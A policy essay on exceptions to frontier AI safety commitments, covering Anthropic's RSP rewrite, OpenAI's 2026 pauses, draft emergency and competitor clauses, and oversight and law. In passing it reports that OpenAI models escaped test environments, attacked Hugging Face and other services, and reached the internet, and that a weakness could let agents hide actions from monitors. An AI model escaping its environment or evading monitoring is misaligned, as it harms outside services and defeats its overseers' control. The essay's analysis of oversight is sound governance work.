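The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its promise to pause. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe three options the company had if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It could pause and fall behind. It could invoke its 2024 escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. Williams and Freund prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise that nobody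 will keep.

Their argument is reasonable, but it leaves out an advantage of invoking an exception. A company that does so has to name the careless rival and say which of its own requirements it is lowering, and the promise still applies to its next model. Anthropic gave up the promise when, by its own account, the situation it feared had not arisen, so it had no rival to name and made no claim that outsiders could test.

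Amendments can also spread. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with frameworks like Anthropic's, many of them modelled on it, and worry that some will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own without also adding new reports, as Anthropic did. Among the five developers, an amendment by the one rated 10 may influence the others more than anything the one rated 3 does. But nobody has shown that a company weakened its policy because Anthropic had. OpenAI's next important changes, in August, made its requirements stricter.

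### The pauses of 2026

Those changes followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as well as four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then allowed these uses again one at a time as it secured them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two further steps, both affecting reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

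| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given; still on hold on 18 August | To gather more evidence that its models behave as intended |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
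| Anthropic | The start of pretraining for new advanced models | Six weeks | Unrelated to any security incident, according to the company |

None of these was a complete halt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued in August. The September pause went further. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says it found during the pause that teams of AI agents, which it had told to attack its defences, had discovered unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks.

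OpenAI wrote in August that its pauses had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. It had no assurance that anyone else would stop. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders later presented the pause as a choice they made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

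This is good evidence against the claim that a leading developer can't stop at all unless its rivals do. OpenAI stopped important work more than once while rivals carried on, and did not use its competitor exception to avoid stopping. In March, Williams and Freund had written that they already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. They meant a pause forced by inadequate safeguards. Anthropic's six-week delay was not that kind of pause, but it does show that the company could bear some lost time.

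But Anthropic's argument for its rewrite is about longer stops, and the pauses are much weaker evidence about those. Suppose a developer is eight weeks ahead of its nearest rival and loses a day of its lead for every day it pauses. An 11-day pause uses up about a fifth of the lead, and a six-week delay uses up three quarters. A six-month pause leaves the developer 18 weeks behind. So a company could pause for two weeks every year and still honestly believe that waiting six months for a safeguard to be built would put it too far behind.

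OpenAI also had strong reasons to stop for its own sake. Its models had attacked other companies, which exposed it to lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, and a model that escapes its developer's control endangers the developer too. A harder test would be a model that works and sells well but might help a stranger make a weapon. Most of that harm would fall on other people, while only the developer would lose out by waiting.

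The pauses also do not show that stopping persuades others to stop. In the earlier example, a developer should stop alone if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that the others will follow. Anthropic denied that its delay had any link with security incidents, so the delay is not clear evidence of following. OpenAI's leaders concluded that developers need common rules. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed that every developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing a series of capability thresholds, partly so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Their proposal did not specify who would enforce it.

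### Can anyone observe a rival's safeguards?

British and American estimates of Japan's battleships were wrong by about a third, even though a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreigners can photograph. Governments in the naval treaties seldom accused a party they suspected of cheating because, by Wright's account, accusing it of breaking international law required solid evidence, and they had none. AI safeguards are harder to see than ships. Outsiders can test how a released model responds to dangerous requests, but only insiders can see whether the developer monitors its models during training or could stop an employee from stealing one.

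A developer can also misjudge its own safeguards. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not monitor all the training runs in which its models used tools, and it learned how weak some of its barriers were only when models got through them. In October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. To rate OpenAI's safeguards accurately in June, a rival would have had to know more about them than OpenAI did.

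This makes it hard for OpenAI to "rigorously confirm" that a rival lacks comparable safeguards, as its own exception requires. A visible disaster at a rival would be some proof, but it would come late, and it would be ambiguous because a developer that discloses its accidents looks worse than one that hides them. If competitors could treat every disclosed incident as evidence of carelessness and loosen their own rules, honest disclosure would help spread the race.

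Developers can't easily compare their models' capabilities, even though capabilities are simpler to measure than safeguards. OpenAI has proposed basing shared thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that the company calculates its published perplexity values with internal software, so outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that these values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

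An independent evaluator with access to several developers could do better, because it could compare their safeguards without revealing one developer's secrets to another. METR and Redwood have shown that such reviewers can find serious faults. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) covered their review and reported OpenAI's claim that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. But the evaluators had not checked the fixes, so a certificate would have had to rely either on the original review, which would have made OpenAI look too careless, or on OpenAI's word.

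Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its own risk reports give some idea of who would qualify to compare competitors. A reviewer must be expert in testing for dangerous capabilities, have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff, and should not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for its income. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. These rules would need changing, because a reviewer comparing competitors would also have to be independent of the rival and of every other company that stood to gain from the verdict.

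Another difficulty is that a comparison between two developers could easily be out of date for both by the time anyone relied on it. Anthropic asks its reviewers to publish comments within 30 days of receiving a report, and since July 2026 a report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. OpenAI took only 11 days to find and repair major flaws.

Some rivals will refuse to admit any evaluator, and a developer then has to decide what the refusal means. The naval powers treated Japan's silence as proof, and they were right. Suppose that 40 of 100 rivals are careless and 36 of them refuse inspection, while 18 of the 60 careful rivals also refuse in order to protect trade secrets. A developer that loosened its safeguards after every refusal would be wrong about the rival in 18 of 54 cases, or one in three. Each of those careful rivals could then point to a competitor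 that really had lowered its standards.

A government could reduce refusals by making inspection compulsory, as it already does for banks. Its inspectors could examine every developer in the country by the same method and return to check the repairs. They would have no such power over a developer abroad, whose government might be as unwilling to disclose its progress as Japan was in 1938.

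## How to write an exception for an AI safety commitment

Before the developer writes exceptions to its testing promise, it should define "new model" and "release". Otherwise it could avoid testing by calling a new model an update, or by giving the model to its largest customers and calling that a trial. Companies usually decide such questions themselves. Anthropic leaves "judgment calls on policy interpretation" to its responsible scaling officer, and under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) an internal advisory group decides whether the rules cover a model when this is unclear. In the draft below, "release" means giving access to anyone outside the company except the testers. A "new model" is any model that the developer has trained further since the model's last outside test, unless the laboratory agrees that the change is trivial.

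A fire at the laboratory, an attack on hospitals and a rival's model release need separate clauses, because a single exception for "extraordinary circumstances" would have to be loose enough to cover all three.

### When the laboratory cannot test

> If an event outside the developer's control prevents the laboratory from testing the model, the developer may use another laboratory on the public list. If no laboratory on the list can start within 30 days, the outside approver may add one. The developer will not release the model until the tests are complete.

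This clause changes who does the tests but not whether they happen. A fire report and a few letters from laboratories are enough proof, and the developer need not give anything up to use the clause because it gains nothing by doing so. The list of substitutes matters because the UK Supreme Court held in the *MUR* shipping case that a party need not accept a substitute unless the contract says so.

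The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a looser exception. Developers sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and it requires independent outside evaluators to test the models that pose the largest risks. A developer may go ahead without an evaluator if it searches early for a qualified one, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer in a hurry therefore has little reason to make evaluators an attractive offer. Under the draft clause, a failed search delays the developer, so it has a reason to pay for spare testing capacity in advance.

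### When hospitals need the model

> (1) The developer may give defenders early access to an untested model if an attack has cut off an essential public service for at least 100,000 people, or will do so within days. (2) The developer must prove to the national cyber authority that the attack meets this test, and to the outside approver that the model helps more than any tested model and that the limits in (3) are in place. Both bodies must confirm this in writing, and each must name a deputy. If either does not reply, the request is refused. (3) Only defenders whom the authority names may use the model, and they must use it on the developer's servers, from computers outside the attacked network. The developer must record every use, keep the weights secret and charge no more than its costs. (4) Access begins three days after the request, or as soon as both bodies agree if the authority certifies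 that waiting would endanger lives. (5) Access ends after seven days. Both bodies may renew it, but for no more than 21 days in total, however many requests the developer makes about the same attack. (6) The developer must announce the exception within 24 hours of opening access. The authority may postpone the announcement by up to 14 days if announcing it sooner would help the attackers. (7) Within 60 days, a reviewer who took no part in the decision must publish a report. If the attack did not meet the test in (1) or the developer exceeded the limits, the developer must delay its next release by 90 days.

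The trigger is based on the number of people who have lost a service rather than a list of kinds of attack, because a court might read a list as narrowly as the court did in *Kel Kim*. The threshold of 100,000 is arbitrary, but an outsider can check within hours whether it has been met.

Two bodies decide, and each answers a different question, so a panic is less likely to mislead both in the same way. The approver has to inspect a list of users, check the server settings and run two models on the attackers' code. This is much easier than certifying that the model is safe, which nobody could do in a day. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered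 significantly worse than that of human researchers.

If either body fails to reply, access stays blocked, so that the developer, which wants the answer, has to chase it. This rule is hard on the hospitals if nobody can be reached. Suppose that each body independently has a one-in-five chance of being unreachable at a weekend. Both will answer only 64 per cent of the time (0.8²). If each has a deputy with the same independent chance of being unreachable, the figure rises to 92 per cent (0.96²).

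The limits on what the exception permits probably matter more than the wording of the trigger, since a real disaster can still serve as a pretext, as it did for Trujillo. Under paragraph 3, the developer has very little to exploit, even in a real attack, because it can't sell the model to the public.

The time limit covers the whole attack, so it can't be extended through repeated renewals, as happened with the Campbell coal plant. The three-day wait comes from the earlier example, where it was the best compromise when a wrongful release did moderate harm. Wrongly giving access to a dozen teams should do moderate harm, but a general release might do more.

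A fixed penalty for using the exception would work badly here because it could deter the developer from helping hospitals but not from racing a rival. The draft therefore bars the developer from profiting from emergency access and imposes the 90-day delay only for misuse. The request and both replies must be in writing so that the reviewer has a dated record.

### When a rival has moved

> 1. If a rival's released model gives a particular kind of dangerous help to anyone who asks, the developer may release its own model before the outside tests for that kind of help are complete. All other tests, including those for loss of control, must be complete.
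> 2. An independent evaluator must test the rival's model, compare the developer's model with it, and confirm in writing that the developer's model gives no more of this help.
> 3. The developer will name the rival, publish the evidence and then wait 30 days before releasing its model.
> 4. The developer will keep its safeguards against this kind of misuse at the published minimum, whatever the rival does.
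> 5. A release under this clause, or under another developer's similar clause, cannot trigger this clause.
> 6. The developer will keep the weights secret. It will withdraw its model after 90 days, or 14 days after the rival withdraws or secures its own, unless the tests are complete.
> 7. The developer will delay its next release by one day for every day that this one came early.

The clause covers only misuse because the argument from marginal risk is much weaker for loss of control. It also covers only released models, because an outsider can test them without the rival's help.

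Paragraphs 4 and 5 are meant to prevent the slide that a matching clause caused among the five developers in the earlier example. A fixed minimum applies regardless of what any developer estimates about the others. Paragraph 5 prevents two developers from each using the other as an excuse, because no one can use the clause until someone has been careless without an excuse.

The waiting period can be much longer than in the hospital clause because waiting mostly costs the developer money. But a long wait also makes the clause worth little to the developer. If the remaining tests would take six weeks, the developer gains 12 days at most and gives them back on its next release. It gains more only if the tests stall for months. A developer that would make the promise without this clause should leave it out. The clause is mainly useful for persuading a developer that otherwise wouldn't sign, as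 the escalator clauses probably persuaded the American navy.

### A weekend attack and a launch date

At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, criminals shut down hospital systems that serve 400,000 people, and ambulances have to turn back. By 9 a.m. the developer has found that its untested model can locate the flaw the criminals used, and has sent its request to the authority and the approver. At noon the authority's duty officer certifies the attack and the danger to patients. The approver's deputy runs the untested model and the best tested one on the attackers' code, checks the limits, and approves the request at 8 p.m. Twelve security teams get access to the untested model that evening, and the developer announces this on Sunday.

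In the second case, the developer plans to launch a model on Tuesday because it expects a rival to launch on Thursday. The laboratory needs another two weeks. On Friday the developer reports a "surge" of break-ins at clinics and asks to release the model to everyone.

| Requirement | Weekend attack | Tuesday launch |
|---|---|---|
| An essential service cut off for 100,000 people | 400,000 people without emergency care | Clinics for 30,000 people, all still open |
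| More help than any tested model | Finds a flaw that tested models miss | A tested model finds the same flaws |
| Access limited to named defenders | Twelve security teams | General sale |
| Decision | Access after 18 hours | Refusal |

The developer can't rely on the other clauses either. The laboratory is slow, but no outside event has prevented it from testing, and even if it had burnt down, the developer could not release the model untested. The rival has not released anything yet, and the developer would still have to wait 30 days after publishing its evidence.

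A real attack on that same Friday would be harder to judge. The developer would apply with mixed motives, and the draft would rightly let it help the hospitals. But emergency access doesn't allow general sale, so the developer would still miss its launch date, and the two bodies don't have to work out why it is asking.

The draft still allows some advantage, since the developer could advertise that the authorities had called on its model, and the twelve teams might buy it later. This distortion is small compared with that of an untested launch.

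### Rewriting the promise instead

Limits on an exception don't matter if the board can replace the commitment one day and release the model the next. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect. It published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, and the chief executive or a person he designates decides whether to make them.

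OpenAI's case shows why an amendment can be hard to judge. Its 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of any model with Critical capabilities until it had specified suitable safeguards. The framework left those safeguards to be written later, and OpenAI said in it that it expected to update the text before reaching that level. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity and that it was rewriting the framework. The timing made it look as if OpenAI was avoiding the rule, but the rule itself required OpenAI to write the missing standards. To tell whether OpenAI had also made its duties easier, one would have to compare the old and new versions.

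The draft needs a further clause:

> A change that weakens this promise or its exceptions takes effect 180 days after the developer publishes it, and does not apply to models already in training. Other changes take effect at once. The outside approver decides whether a change weakens the promise. This clause also covers changes to itself.

The distinction between weakening and strengthening matters because many amendments are improvements. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers and to request reviews, and delaying that change by six months would have helped nobody. A single revision can also weaken some terms and strengthen others. In July, the company narrowed the staff entitled to see completely unredacted risk reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The same version required the company to disclose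 when it redacts the public text. Under the draft, the disclosure rule would have taken effect in July and the narrower circulation in January.

A developer could still ignore its own notice period, so the clause needs to give an outside party the right to object. The developer can write the promise into contracts, so that customers can sue. It can require consent to changes from a body it doesn't control. Or a law can make the published text binding.

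### Who could say no

Anthropic's Trust is the strongest existing candidate inside a company to hold a veto, because its trustees are financially independent and already receive regular briefings. Anthropic could give them a veto over changes to its safety policy by requiring their consent instead of consultation. The Trust can also elect a majority of the directors, so directors who ignored it would risk being replaced.

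But a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement, as Anthropic explained in 2023. The required majority rises as the Trust gains more power over the board. This override protects the company against trustees who behave badly, but investors who wanted an untested model on the market could also use it. The trustees would also need a duty officer for weekend emergencies, since overseers who normally review long reports may not be able to answer within hours.

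At OpenAI, the equivalent body is the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2025) said it had authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted for OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. But a release that the chief executive has approved goes ahead unless the committee acts to stop it. The internal advisory group is weaker, because the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it.

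Some observers expect little of these bodies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, predicts that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants, and that the committee and the board would not object, and would not succeed if they did. Its best evidence is an earlier framework's promise of independent audits of test results, which the commentary says OpenAI ignored.

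Outside evaluators have fewer ties to the company. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Later that month several developers signed a White House accord that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results.

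OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms fall short of what an approver would need:

- **Time.** Apollo has four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of six weeks. An attack might come in the seventh.
- **Access.** Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security grounds, among others, and chooses which employees its assessors may speak to.
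- **Publication.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. It can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It may say that OpenAI refused to attest.

Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he concludes that the assessments don't meet the September pledge. They do improve on some earlier practice. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about a model before publication. Apollo's terms let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but OpenAI can't request them merely because a finding is unfavourable.

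Even with better access, these evaluators were brought in to investigate and report. Neither company has announced that any of them can block a release. A developer would have to grant that power in writing. Some evaluators might not want it, because an organisation that approves a release shares the blame if it goes wrong.

An approver's other business with the AI company also matters. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators not be owned or governed by AI companies, have no other significant business with them, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, appears to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic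 and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation. Goodfire's work for OpenAI is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm. Accenture and Goodfire may both do useful work, but neither should have the power to approve an exception.

A nonprofit such as METR, with its own funding and a permanent team on site, is probably the best choice available for the hospital clause. It would already know the model when the request arrived.

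### Waivers and changes in law and government policy

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has no procedure for waiving a safety promise. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but they largely choose what to promise. An exception written into the framework would have some legal force, because a developer that went beyond it would be violating the framework. The Act is much weaker on amendments. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so it can change a rule and release a model before disclosing or justifying the change.

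The Act is stricter about rivals in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangerous information that is already publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source isn't a general-purpose AI model. A developer could therefore rely on this exclusion if the information were in a textbook, but not if it were available only from a competitor's chatbot.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 in an amended form that closely follows California's law. The stricter version that the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. The EU code requires developers to record how and why they changed their frameworks and to give the EU's AI Office the new text within five business days. That deadline is shorter than California's, but neither rule requires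 consent to the change.

Companies have also separated what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules. It contains no competitor exception, and it commits the company to present material changes to the safety committee "for oversight" and publish its reasons within 30 days. The competitor exception is in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI says covers practices that go beyond the law. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document. A testing promise would be easier to enforce if it were in the document that California's law covers.

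A state may also be willing to sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, citing 80 incidents. The case may show how closely a court will examine a developer's safety practices.

The American government has written true waivers for its own use of AI.

| | Federal agencies (memorandum M-25-21, 2025) | The Pentagon (directive 3000.09, 2023) |
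|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | Minimum safeguards, including testing before use, for AI with a high impact on people's rights or safety | Senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding |
| Trigger for a waiver | The safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Urgent military need |
| Who decides | The agency's own chief AI officer, in writing | The deputy secretary of defense |
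| Safeguards that remain | Any that the officer has not waived | Legal review |

Both waivers have features worth copying. The agency's officer must base the decision on a risk assessment of the particular system, so she can't waive testing for everything at once. The Pentagon's waiver leaves the legal review in place even in an emergency, much as the draft keeps its limits on access. But in both cases the organisation that wants to use the system also decides whether to grant the waiver. The phrase "unacceptably impede critical operations" is also nearly as loose as the earlier "circumstances that make testing impractical". A government department answers to Congress and the courts for how it uses such discretion, but a developer that copied the wording would have no comparable overseer.

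### Two sets of objections

People who want no exceptions would point out that an attacked hospital is a terrible place to try an untested model. The attackers may control the defenders' computers, and the model might do something nobody intended. The rule about clean computers deals with the first danger if everyone follows it. To deal with the second, the drafters could add a rule that the model may only suggest repairs, which people then carry out.

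The objection still has force when the possible harm is very large. Suppose emergency access saves 20 lives on average, and a disaster would kill 100,000 people. The exception is then worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of that disaster. Nobody could show that the risk from an untested model is that low. But the developer's own staff already use the model, so only the risk added by the exception counts, and opponents would have to explain why access for twelve supervised teams adds that much. If early results suggested that the model could help build a biological weapon, the case for refusing would be much stronger, and a cautious developer could exclude such models from the clause.

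People who want wide discretion object that the draft exception is too narrow. It doesn't allow the model to help in an attack that cuts off hospital care for 60,000 people, or in a dangerous epidemic where it could speed up work on a vaccine. The developer could cover epidemics by naming a health authority alongside the cyber authority. The attack is excluded because the exception uses a numerical threshold, which outsiders can check. Lowering that threshold would let in more real emergencies but also more false ones.

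They can also cite Anthropic's experience. The company found that specific testing methods became outdated as research advanced, and it revised its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July 2026 because the idea had proved hard to define in measurable terms. This is good evidence against fixing technical details in a promise that is hard to change. It is weaker evidence against the draft, which fixes dates, signatures and limits on access but lets the laboratory choose the tests. The draft also avoids a problem that Williams and Freund describe in Anthropic's old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would bring burdensome duties, so the company had a reason not to declare it. The draft requires a test of every new model, whatever the developer thinks of its capabilities.

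The 180-day notice period is harder to defend. A mistake in the promise could delay a harmless model for half a year, and the approver might refuse to classify the correction as harmless. The drafters could let the approver shorten the period, but that would give one organisation even more power. A developer that dislikes this can decline to make the promise, since none of these laws requires it to accept an outsider's veto.
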